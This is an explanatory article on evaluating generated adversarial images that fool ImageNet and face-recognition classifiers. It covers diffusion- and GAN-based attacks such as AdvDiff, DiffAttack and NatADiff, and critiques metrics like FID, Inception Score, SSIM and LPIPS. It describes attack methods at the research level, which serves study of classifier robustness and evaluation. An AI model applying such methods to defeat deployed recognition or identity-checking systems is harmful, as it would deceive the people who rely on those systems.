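# Measuring the realism and detectability of generated adversarial images

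## Generated adversarial images and what it means to call one realistic

A generated adversarial image is made with a generative model and looks ordinary to people, but an image classifier labels it wrongly. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. In most research on these images, the list is the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. Researchers make these images to find out where classifiers fail, and because many defences against older attacks do not stop them. Anyone can run the classifier to confirm that it gets an image wrong, but showing that the image looks ordinary is much harder. Researchers have tried to do this with distances between sets of images, quality scores for single images, human ratings, and tests of whether detection software flags the image.

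### What the pixel bound used to settle

In the general sense, an adversarial example is an input made so that a classifier mislabels it while people still see the correct class. The older method starts from a photograph x that the classifier f labels correctly. The attacker searches for an image x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, for a small ε fixed in advance. The distance is often the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, set ε to 8/255 for the pixel attacks in their comparison, so no pixel value may change by more than about 3% of its range.

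The bound kept the change hard to see and also justified keeping the original image's label without asking a person to check it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers could previously assume they knew the true class of x′ because x′ lay so close to an image from a labelled dataset. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes it as widely accepted that a small geometric distance keeps the meaning of the original intact.

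The L∞ bound was never a very good measure of visibility. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues show one photograph under several attacks, including their own 2023 attack, DiffAttack. Three pixel attacks with an L∞ distance of 0.063 leave visible noise. DiffAttack's version has an L∞ distance of 0.84, more than thirteen times as large, but looks almost the same as the clean photograph. They hand-picked the example, but its point is sound. Slightly shifting the edge of a dark object changes some pixels from nearly black to nearly white, yet the picture still looks fine. Faint speckle on a clear sky is easy to notice even though it changes each pixel very little.

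Song and colleagues dropped the bound. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x that looks realistic to people and for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label people would give it. In their example, an attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but an attacker without that limit can manufacture a new one with a different font or a smaller size, as long as drivers still recognise it as a stop sign. The definition now requires images to look realistic to people, but no formula checks whether they do.

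### Synthesised images and edited photographs

The first of these attacks used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Song and colleagues used a variant whose generator also takes a class label. After training it, they chose a class and a random starting vector z⁰, then adjusted z to lower a loss with three terms. The first term falls as the victim model, the classifier under attack, assigns a higher probability to a wrong label. The second penalises values of z far from z⁰, so that the search does not produce the same image every time. The third falls as a separate classifier, trained along with the GAN, assigns a higher probability to the intended class. Their images were digits and faces, which GANs of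 the time could generate well.

Diffusion models have since become the dominant image generators. In training, noise gradually destroys real images while a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a class label or a text prompt. An attacker can add an adjustment at each step. After an ordinary denoising step, AdvDiff applies the update x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² s ∇ log p_f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁), which moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the victim classifier's probability for the wrong label yₐ. The size of the move depends on the strength s and the noise level σₜ. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) adds a second adjustment through the text prompt. To make an image of a burger that a classifier labels "banana", it steers the model partly with a prompt naming both things, on the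 theory that classifiers often use features of another class as shortcuts.

All of these images are synthesised without a source photograph. Other attacks edit a real photograph, which they first have to encode in the model. DiffAttack runs the denoising process backwards to find the noisy latent (the model's internal representation) from which the model would reproduce the photo. It then alters that latent until a stand-in classifier fails, and denoises it again, while a constraint on the model's attention maps preserves the layout. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach with ACA, an attack built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. ACA bounds the change in the latent rather than in the pixels.

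*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diff-PGD, which adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph, denoises it, and computes the attack on the denoised result. It outputs two images. One obeys an ordinary L∞ bound, so it is not unrestricted. The other is the denoised version, which Xue and colleagues describe as both realistic and adversarial. A quality score for Diff-PGD could belong to either image, so readers need to know which one was scored.

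Which measurements make sense depends on whether an image was edited or synthesised. Researchers can compare an edited photograph with its original, either by computing a full-reference score or by showing people both versions. They cannot do this for a synthesised image because it has no original, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note of NatADiff in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. A full-reference score between a NatADiff burger and a photograph of a burger would measure the difference between two separate burgers.

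As a partial substitute, a researcher can run the same diffusion model from the same starting noise without adversarial guidance and compare the two outputs. Collins and colleagues did something like this and found that images made with AdvDiff-style guidance barely differ from their unguided counterparts. The difference amounts to a small perturbation like those in older attacks. NatADiff images differ visibly from their counterparts. The comparison helps show what the attack changed, but the unguided image is also generated, so both may look equally fake.

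Some recent attacks fall between the two families. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) first generate a clean scene and then attack it by inversion, much as DiffAttack does with a photograph. Each adversarial image can therefore be compared with an original, but that original is also generated.

### Five questions under one word

When a paper calls its images realistic, natural, stealthy or imperceptible, it may be answering any of these:

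1. Is the class still right? This is label preservation, and in the end only people can settle it.
2. Does the image, seen alone, look like a photograph? This is naturalness.
3. Can people tell that someone altered it? This is imperceptibility.
4. Does it resemble its original?
5. Does software flag it? The software may be a synthetic-image detector, which looks for signs of a generative model, or an adversarial-input detector, which looks for signs of an attack.

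An adversarial image can fairly be called both realistic and obviously altered. For example, an attacker might use an image editor to replace the lawn in a photograph of a golden retriever with a snowfield at dusk, so that a classifier outputs "Arctic fox". People still see a golden retriever, so the class is right. The picture passes for a photograph and raises no suspicion when shown alone, but the change is obvious beside the original. It resembles the original poorly because most of the frame has changed. A synthetic-image detector may well flag it, since a generative model has redrawn the whole picture, while an adversarial-input detector tuned to faint noise may miss it.

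Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, make images of roughly this sort by searching over written editing instructions for background, weather and surface material. Their images score 0.78 to 0.80 for similarity to the originals, measured using the features of a vision network. ColorFool, an older attack that only recolours parts of a photo, scores 0.95 to 0.96. Whether the lower score is a fault depends on what one wants to measure, since the method was meant to change the scene. By contrast, the noisy pixel attacks in the DiffAttack figure keep the right class and closely match the original, but their grain is plainly visible.

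Papers mix up these questions from the start. The ACA paper lists imperceptibility and photorealism as a single criterion, the first in its list for an ideal attack. It then writes the attack as an optimisation problem with the constraint that the image "is natural". It largely assumes that this constraint is met, because the generative model learned from millions of natural images and so its output should look natural. The paper's attack success rate is simply the percentage of images that the classifier gets wrong.

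Dai and colleagues use "imperceptible" in yet another sense, to mean that an adversarial image does not stand out among the ordinary outputs of the same generator. That is a useful test of what the attack adds, but it is easy to pass if the generator is bad. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest held that year whose rules explicitly allowed "large and visible modifications" provided that they do not disturb normal human observation. The snowfield retriever would presumably qualify under those rules. If the rule were that people must not notice any alteration, whether it qualified would depend on what the raters saw next to it.

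### The SCOOTER definition

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human evaluation of these attacks, complain of this imprecision and offer a formal definition. Take an original image x with exactly one correct label, which the victim f gets right, and let x′ be a version of it produced by some transformation that no pixel-space norm bound describes. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

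- Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
- Attack success: f(x′) differs from the label that people most often give to x′.
- Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R_H is a human rating of how modified an image looks and Δ is a tolerance. Their own study uses Δ = 0.2.

The preliminaries require that f label x correctly and that x have only one valid label. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success without changing an image that f already mislabelled, or by switching f from one correct label to another, such as from "desk" to "keyboard" for an image of a desk with a keyboard on it.

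The third condition is unusual in requiring only that people rate x′ about as they rate the real images, not that x′ look unmodified. Fazlija and colleagues deliberately tie it to the source distribution, the collection the originals came from, rather than to photorealism. Many ImageNet photographs are old and low in resolution, with uneven lighting and artifacts that look odd to a modern viewer. An adversarial image that reproduces these quirks fits its source even if it is not a beautiful photograph. This wording also covers attacks on non-photographic material, such as virtual-reality assets.

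Because the condition compares averages, an attack can meet it even if a few of its images look obviously modified. The condition also uses an absolute value, so under a literal reading, an attack would fail if its images looked much *less* modified than real ImageNet photos.

The definition still covers ACA and its relatives, since a budget in a learned latent space leaves the pixels free to change, but it excludes synthesised images. Fazlija and colleagues leave these out "for simplicity", because semantic preservation and Δ-imperceptibility both need an original. Semantic preservation seems adaptable, since the class given to the generator can replace the original's label. Song and colleagues did this in 2018, when they had crowd workers label each image. Imperceptibility is harder to adapt. One could compare average ratings of synthesised images with average ratings of photographs from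 the same classes, without pairing them. But it is strange to ask how modified a picture looks when there was no original to modify, and raters would probably judge naturalness instead.

### Label flipping

Suppose an attacker asks a generator for a mushroom and steers it until the classifier outputs "banana". The image may now show a banana, in which case the classifier is right. The attack still counts as a success because the output doesn't match the original label.

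Dai and colleagues argue that in GAN attacks, a gradient that favours the target class can easily turn the whole image into a member of that class, because a GAN's latent vector is short and the image is very sensitive to it. They show GAN images that were meant to be the digit 0 or mushrooms but turned into the target, and they warn that such cases can't be identified from the attack success rate. In their runs against the classifier ResNet-50, the success rates were similar, at 96.8% for the BigGAN attack and 99.8% for AdvDiff.

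Dai and colleagues' charge that attacks can flip an image's true label is plausible, but they do not count how often this happens. Under the heading "True ASR" they give quality scores, not a success rate with the flipped images removed. Their main statistical evidence is that attacking BigGAN lowers its precision (roughly, how many generated images fall among the real ones) from 0.95 to 0.81 and raises its recall (how much of the real variety the generated images cover) from 0.21 to 0.35. They attribute the rise in recall to flipped labels, but other kinds of added variety could also raise it. The charge does not apply in the same way to the 2018 results of Song and colleagues, who took the majority label of five human workers as the truth for each image.

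Song and colleagues require o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label a human gives the image and f(x) is the classifier's label, while the formula in *AdvDiff* requires y ≠ f(x), where y is the label given to the generator. If the generator is given "mushroom" and produces a banana, o(x) and f(x) are both "banana" while y is still "mushroom", so the image counts as adversarial under the *AdvDiff* formula but not under Song and colleagues'. *AdvDiff* also says that people should still see y in the image, but a script that computes success rates does not check this.

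Realism scores can't reliably show whether an adversarial image has changed class, since the changed image can still look realistic, so a person has to check. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (2025) acknowledges that true labels for generated digits are hard to get without manual checking, and reports that a few of its own images had changed class, such as a 1 that became a 7.

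Diffusion attacks can also add features of the target class to an image. NatADiff does this deliberately and relies on people still seeing the image as its true class. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that their guidance towards a competing class can introduce features of that class when the guidance is strong. In one version of their attack, Jiang and colleagues place a small but genuine object of the target class in the background. People may agree that the main subject is unchanged, but the classifier's label still matches something in the picture. The SCOOTER definition does not clearly rule this out, because its single-label requirement applies only to the original image.

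Song, Go and Jung count an attempt as a failure if the editing instruction names an ImageNet category and the classifier then outputs that category. This happened with 0.9 to 6.5% of their instructions. The rule covers objects that the instruction mentions, but not ones that the editor adds unprompted.

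## Scores that compare whole sets of images

A synthesised adversarial image has no original to compare it with, but researchers can compare a set of such images with a set of photographs. Attack papers often score edited photographs this way too. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which many papers report as a measure of image quality, with lower scores being better. FID gives some indication of how natural a set of images is, but it doesn't score individual images.

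### How FID works

The researcher first passes every image through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Just before its final layer, which assigns the label, the network has reduced the image to 2,048 numbers, called features. For each set, the researcher averages these features to get a mean vector μ and computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The last step treats each set as a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with that mean and covariance, and computes a distance between the two:

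FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term grows as the averages move apart. The second term is a trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and grows as the spreads become more different. With a single feature, the covariance matrix is a variance. If one set has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the first term is (0 − 1)² = 1. The second is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, so the FID is 2.

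FID compares only means and covariances, so it can miss large differences between distributions. A feature that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as does a standard normal distribution. The FID between them is zero, even though their shapes are very different. FID also ignores labels. If an attack turned every mushroom into a banana and every banana into a mushroom, the set's FID could stay exactly the same. A few terrible images also have little effect on the mean. If ten images in a thousand go wrong in the same way, they contribute one ten-thousandth as much to FID's first term as they would if all thousand did.

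### Inception Score, kernel distance, precision and recall

The Inception Score uses the labels that Inception gives the generated images, and no photographs at all. It is

IS = exp( E[ D_KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, p(y) is the average of those lists over the set, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one list is from the other. The score is high when each image gets one confident label and the labels vary across the set. On ImageNet it runs from 1 to 1,000. A generator that made a single clear picture for each class, over and over, could reach the top. As Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, note, the score takes no account of variety within a class. It also doesn't check whether the labels are right, which is awkward for adversarial images. An attack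 that replaced confident right labels with equally varied and confident wrong ones would leave it intact.

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. It uses the same features as FID but doesn't fit a Gaussian. The similarity of two images with features x and y is k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. KID is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. A low KID means that the two sets' features are similar in mean, covariance and skew. The within-set averages leave out each image's comparison with itself. This makes KID unbiased, which means that over many repeated samples it averages to the true value, even when the samples are small. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) cites an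 empirical comparison in which KID outperformed both FID and the Inception Score. Chong and Forsyth suspect that KID never caught on because it varies a lot between samples.

Precision and recall separately measure the realism and variety of generated images, which FID combines into one score. In the usual version, the researcher draws a sphere around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images. A generator that only produced copies of one real photograph would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

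### A thousand images are too few

Estimating FID from a finite sample introduces small errors in the means and covariances, which push the score upwards. This matters more for attacks than for ordinary image generators, because attack papers often use 1,000 images or fewer, while researchers usually score a generator on 10,000 or 50,000.

Suppose two sets of n images come from the same source, with d independent features that each have mean 0 and variance 1. The true distance is zero, but each set's estimated mean for a feature has a random error with variance 1/n, so the difference between the two estimates has variance 2/n. The first term of FID sums the squares of these differences over all features, so it averages 2d/n. With 2,048 features, that is about 4.1 for 1,000 images per set, 8.2 for 500, and 0.08 for 50,000.

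The error in the covariance term can be far larger. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 images has nonzero variance in at most 999 directions, so its variance is zero in at least 1,049 of the 2,048. Even if the other set's covariance were known exactly, each of those directions would add (1 − 0)² = 1, for a total of at least 1,049 between two sets with no real difference. Inception features vary mostly along far fewer directions than this toy example assumes, so the actual error is much smaller, but it is still large enough to obscure the differences between attacks.

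Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested their 2026 black-box attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and also computed the FID of those photographs before any attack. The unmodified photographs scored 57.8, probably mainly because of sampling error, though the choice of reference images and their processing could contribute. The lowest-scoring of their six unguided attacks got 57.6, marginally better than the photographs it had edited.

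Chong and Forsyth show that the bias also depends on the generator. FID is a curved function of noisy averages, and the average of a curved function is not the function of the average. Expanding it gives

E[FID_N] = FID_∞ + K/N + O(1/N²)

where N is the number of generated images and K differs from one generator to another. When they plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs, they got straight lines with very different slopes. They also trained two GANs of identical design separately and found that which of them had the better FID depended on N. Giving every method the same number of images therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. Repeating the measurement doesn't expose the problem either. Over 50 runs with 50,000 images each, BigGAN's FID had a standard deviation of only 0.06 around a mean of 9.94, because every run carried the same bias.

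To correct for this bias, they compute FID at fifteen sample sizes, fit a straight line against 1/N, where N is the sample size, and take the line's value where 1/N is zero. They tested this by predicting the FID of 100,000 images from 50,000, and the predictions were very close. The Inception Score has the opposite bias, so small samples lower it, which makes the images look worse, and the same extrapolation works. But the smallest sample they allow is 5,000 images, so the correction can't be applied as it stands to an attack tested on 1,000 photographs.

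The bias should matter less when every attack edits the same photographs and the researcher uses one reference set throughout, because most of the bias is then common to all the attacks. It then makes sense to compare how far each attack's FID rises above that of the clean photographs. In tests by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, their unguided Latent-ZOsignSGD attack scored 59.6 at the larger query budget, DiffAttack scored 65.4, and a pixel attack called PI-FGSM scored 94.0. DiffAttack's FID is about a tenth higher than Latent-ZOsignSGD's, but its rise above the clean photographs is about four times as large, at 7.6 points compared with 1.8. Subtracting the clean photographs' score is harder to justify for NatADiff, which scored 66.1, because it synthesises new images, and their bias may differ from that of the photographs.

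### Realistic compared with what?

Two FIDs are comparable only if they use the same reference set, and attack papers use very different ones. One option is the attacked photographs' own originals. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, did this with 1,000 ImageNet images. Their method came second in the 2021 ImageNet contest, and they converted FID into a score where higher is better:

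Score = 100 × √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200)

An FID of 0 scores 100, an FID of 50 scores 86.6, and an FID of 200 or more scores 0. Because of the square root in the formula, raising the FID from 0 to 20 lowers the score by only about 5 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 lowers the score by nearly 32. Small differences between scores close to 100 can therefore reflect sizeable differences in FID. For example, two pixel attacks called PGD and MIM scored 99.00 and 96.85 against the classifier VGG19. Working backwards from these scores gives FIDs of about 4.0 and 12.4.

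Xiang and colleagues' own attack scored 99.65 on VGG19, which corresponds to an FID of about 1.4. This FID, computed on 1,000 images, is far lower than the 57.8 that untouched photographs got elsewhere because the attacked images were compared with their own originals. With that reference, unmodified images have an FID of exactly zero, and the sampling errors of the two sets mostly cancel because the sets show the same scenes. FID then measures how far the attack moved the set from the originals, which is closer to resemblance than to naturalness.

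In *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) compare the images from their attack, RiskyDiff, with a more unusual reference set, the real images that the victim model already gets wrong. They argue that a low FID against ordinary data rewards typical images, when an attack should produce images like those on which the model fails. This reference makes sense for finding realistic failures, but the photographs a classifier gets wrong presumably include many cluttered, ambiguous or mislabelled ones, so being close to them doesn't mean looking like a good photograph. The reference set also changes with the victim, because each model makes different mistakes, so an FID for ResNet-50 isn't comparable with one for another victim, even in the same table.

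The reference set may also be very small. On PACS, a dataset of seven classes in several artistic styles, the models correctly classified about 95% of held-out images from the training style, which leaves few errors to compare with. Yu and colleagues got FIDs between 46 and 79 on PACS, where they generated 840 images per method, and between 10 and 27 on ImageNet, where they generated 20,000 per method. Some of that gap surely comes from sample size.

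FIDs from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same attack. DiffAttack has an FID of 20.5 in the tests by Dai and colleagues and 65.4 in those by Chen, Cheng and colleagues. Similar scores can also mislead. With ResNet-50 as the victim, Dai and colleagues report an FID of 16.2 for AdvDiff, and Yu and colleagues report 15.7, but AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 99.8% of the time in the first test and only 12.5% of the time in the second. The second FID appears to cover every image generated, most of which were not adversarial. Researchers should report whether their FID includes failed attempts, since these are often the images that the attack changed least.

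Inception takes inputs of a fixed size, so other images must be resized first, and the resizing functions in common software libraries introduce jagged artifacts. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that small inconsistencies in resizing can produce vastly different FIDs. They released a standard implementation, clean-FID, which Yu and colleagues used.

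FID is also a weak check on whether images still show the intended category, whatever reference images are used. Yu and colleagues varied the strength of their attack on NICO++, a dataset with 60 categories. Raising the strength from 10 to 30 increased ResNet-50's error rate from 40.2% to 65.7%, but FID rose only from 17.5 to 19.6. When they inspected the images, they found that many more no longer showed the intended category above a strength of 20.

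### When the measuring instrument is a classifier

FID is computed from the features of an image classifier, and adversarial attacks are designed to disturb such features. In a 2018 discussion of GAN training, Bińkowski and colleagues wrote that "fixed representations can easily be tricked", citing adversarial examples. An attack could in principle raise FID greatly with an invisible change. It could also lower FID by pushing the images' features towards the reference average, without making the images look better.

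The figures of Xiang and colleagues contain what looks like a case of the first kind, though they don't comment on it. They ran four pixel attacks against five victims, always with the same limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to any pixel. Converted back from their scores, the FIDs of three of them are:

| Pixel attack | Victim: VGG19 | Victim: ResNet-152 | Victim: Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
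| PGD | 4.0 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| MIM | 12.4 | 11.5 | 35.9 |
| FGSM | 18.7 | 17.8 | 38.1 |

For three of the four attacks, FID at least doubles when the victim is Inception-v3, the same kind of network that computes FID. The simplest explanation is that the attacks on Inception disturbed the features that FID measures. The score that Xiang and colleagues derive from LPIPS, a distance based on a different network, changes much less. For MIM, it goes from 94.48 on VGG19 to 92.16 on Inception-v3. The fourth attack, DIM, also fits this explanation. It was designed to work on networks other than the one used to create the images, and its FID is already about 51 on VGG19 and rises only to 60 on Inception-v3. Inception models usually take larger input images than the others, which might account for part of the increase in FID.

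Attacks on other classifiers don't always have this effect. Latent-ZOsignSGD cut the average accuracy of the eleven classifiers it attacked from 89.4% to 12.1%, while FID rose by less than two points. That FID is an average over all eleven, though, and one of them was Inception-v3, which is closely related to the network used to compute FID.

The Inception Score is affected even more, because it depends directly on Inception's output labels. An attack that makes Inception split its prediction between "mushroom" and "banana" lowers the score, however natural the picture looks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "heavily affected by the transferability of adversarial examples", meaning how often images made to fool one classifier also fool another. Their images were made to fool ResNet-50. AdvDiff's images fooled Inception-v3 14.9% of the time and had an Inception Score of 343.8.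 An untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, fooled it 42.7% of the time and scored 220.8. So part of AdvDiff's high score comes from failing to fool Inception. Transferability can't explain all of the differences in score, because the rival attack AdvDiffuser fooled Inception-v3 only 20.0% of the time but scored 206.8.

### What AdvDiff's scores show

Dai and colleagues offer the fullest set-level comparison between GAN and diffusion attacks. They also score each generator before any attack, so readers can separate the attack's effect from the generator's own quality. The table below groups each attack with its generator. The GAN attacks follow the 2018 method of Song, Shu and colleagues, and LDM is the latent diffusion model behind AdvDiff. sFID is a variant of FID that uses features from earlier in the network, which keep more information about where things are in the image.

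| Images | FID ↓ | sFID ↓ | Inception Score ↑ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN, no attack | 41.9 | 50.2 | 26.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| SAGAN, attacked | 52.8 | 52.2 | 12.5 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| BigGAN, no attack | 19.3 | 45.7 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| BigGAN, attacked | 25.4 | 52.1 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| LDM, no attack | 12.3 | 25.4 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff | 16.2 | 30.4 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
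| AdvDiff, untargeted | 22.8 | 33.4 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| DiffAttack | 20.5 | 40.2 | 264.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiffuser | 26.8 | 38.6 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

AdvDiff has the best FID, sFID, Inception Score and precision of any attack in the table, but much of its lead over the GAN attacks comes from starting with a better generator. AdvDiff and the BigGAN attack both raise the FID of their underlying generators, LDM and BigGAN, by 32%. The GAN attack raises sFID proportionally less, by 14% against AdvDiff's 20%. In absolute terms, AdvDiff adds 3.9 points of FID and the BigGAN attack adds 6.1. A gap of two points between a GAN and a diffusion model is hard to interpret, because Chong and Forsyth found that the bias differs between generators, and Dai and colleagues don't state how many images they scored.

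AdvDiff's clearest advantage over the BigGAN attack is in the Inception Score, which falls by 11% for AdvDiff and 48% for BigGAN. But transferability distorts this score the most, and the BigGAN attack fooled Inception-v3 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as AdvDiff.

Dai and colleagues interpret lower precision as a sign of worse images and higher recall as a sign of flipped labels. This interpretation fits BigGAN but not SAGAN. Attacking SAGAN raises precision from 0.50 to 0.58, which would mean that the attack improved the images, but it also makes FID 26% worse. AdvDiff's recall also rises slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75, although Dai and colleagues say that it barely produces any flipped labels.

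The comparison among the diffusion attacks is more informative because they share a generator. Dai and colleagues ran DiffAttack on images produced by LDM so that it would start from the same kind of material as AdvDiff. AdvDiff's FID is about 4 points lower than DiffAttack's and more than 10 lower than AdvDiffuser's, but the AdvDiffuser result depends on their own implementation because they had no official code. FID also did not separate the visible noise of AutoAttack, a pixel attack, from the output of a diffusion model. AutoAttack's FID is 26.5 and AdvDiffuser's is 26.8, although Dai and colleagues describe AutoAttack's image quality as much worse than that of the unrestricted attacks.

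### FID on faces

Work on face recognition uses the same scores. In the face-recognition *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) alter a photo of one person so that an identity-checking system accepts it as another. They tested the attack on 1,000 faces from each of two datasets and reported an FID of 27.58, which they call competitive. Four of the five earlier attacks in their comparison have a lower (better) FID, the lowest being 22.58 for Adv-Diffusion. The fifth, a noise-based attack called TIP-IM, has an FID of 38.73.

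The order reverses on SSIM, which compares the structure of each image with that of its original. The face-recognition DiffAttack has the highest value, 0.961, and Adv-Diffusion has 0.805. Both rankings can be correct, because an attack may keep every face structurally close to its source but give them all the same faint change in texture, which shifts the average features of the set. It is also possible to redraw each face considerably and still produce a varied set of plausible faces. Ahmadieh and Karimian conclude from their scores that the images are natural and "visually indistinguishable", but FID and SSIM are computed without anyone looking at the images.

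The five-point gap in FID is weak evidence. With 1,000 faces, a difference of that size could come from sampling bias. Inception also learned its features from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are mostly animals and objects, with hardly any for people. Nothing in that training favored features that capture the small flaws that make a face look wrong to a person.

### Replacing Inception

Doubts about FID extend beyond adversarial images. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked people to tell generated images from real ones, in what was then the largest human study of image generators. They compared the results with 17 automatic metrics and found that none correlated strongly with human judgement. People found images from the best diffusion models more realistic than FID suggested.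 Greater variety in the other models' images did not explain the mismatch, which Stein and colleagues attribute partly to the reliance on Inception. They recommend using features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. If the same bias applies to attacks, AdvDiff's FID may understate how much better its images look than those of the GAN attacks.

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distance called CMMD. It works like KID, but it takes its features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and measures similarity with a Gaussian function of the distance between two images' features. CMMD has an unbiased estimator and doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve. The paper reports that FID can contradict human ratings and fail to detect increasing distortion, and that its results change with sample size.

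An unbiased distance would remove the most obvious problem with 1,000-image tests. Using a different network to compute it would also make the measurement less dependent on the classifiers under attack, but adversarial images can fool other networks too, and some attacks use the replacement networks directly. RiskyDiff, for example, starts from CLIP features drawn from a distribution fitted to real images of the intended class, and at each step it pushes the image towards a higher CLIP match with the class name. A CLIP-based distance would therefore partly measure something RiskyDiff had already optimised.

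## Scores given to single images

Because FID can't show which images are flawed, attack papers also report scores computed one image at a time. These include full-reference scores, which need an original image for comparison, and no-reference scores, which use only the image being scored. Papers usually report only the average over the test set, which can hide a minority of ruined images.

### Comparing an image with its original

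The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window across both images and compares the contents. For windows x and y,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean brightness in a window, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when both windows get lighter and darker in the same places. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the constants C₁ and C₂ are usually 6.5 and 58.5. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

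Unlike the L∞ bound, SSIM reflects how much easier noise is to see on a smooth surface. If an attack adds random noise of plus or minus 8 to every pixel, the noise has a variance of 64. On a flat grey patch, σₓ² and σₓᵧ are zero, so SSIM is 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or about 0.48. On a patch of gravel with a variance of 1,600, the same noise gives an SSIM of (3,200 + 58.5)/(3,264 + 58.5), or about 0.98.

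LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the features of an image-classification network. Both images go through the network, and at several layers the features at each position are scaled to unit length and subtracted:

LPIPS(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡₕw − ŷˡ₀ₕw)‖²

Here ŷˡ and ŷˡ₀ are the scaled features of the two images at layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, and wₗ contains one weight per feature. The LPIPS weights were trained on the choices of people who saw an image patch and picked which of two distorted versions was closer to it. Lower scores are better, and identical images score 0.

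The two scores can disagree sharply. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares ten attacks, including its own, which edits a photograph with Stable Diffusion and uses a detailed automatic caption to keep the content stable. ColorFool, which only recolours, has a high SSIM of 0.94 but a poor LPIPS of 0.51. The SCA attack has a lower SSIM of 0.82 but the best LPIPS, 0.14. This makes sense if SSIM mostly measures edges and shading, which recolouring preserves.

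A good full-reference score may also mean only that the attack did very little. In the 2026 tests by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, their Latent-SimBA attack had the best value on all seven full-reference scores, with an LPIPS of 0.077 at the smaller query budget. But the victim models still classified 79.6% of its images correctly, compared with 89.4% before the attack. DiffAttack had an LPIPS of 0.143 and cut accuracy to 39.4%.

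Scores from different papers are hard to compare here too. ACA's LPIPS is 0.60 in the tests by Pan and colleagues and 0.39 in those by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, although both used the same collection of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks may have used different stand-in classifiers, and LPIPS has versions built on different networks.

### When there is no original

Software can compute SSIM and LPIPS for any two images of the same size. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.18 and an LPIPS of 0.74 for NatADiff, although they warn that its images have no originals to compare with. These are roughly the scores of unrelated images and don't measure NatADiff's quality.

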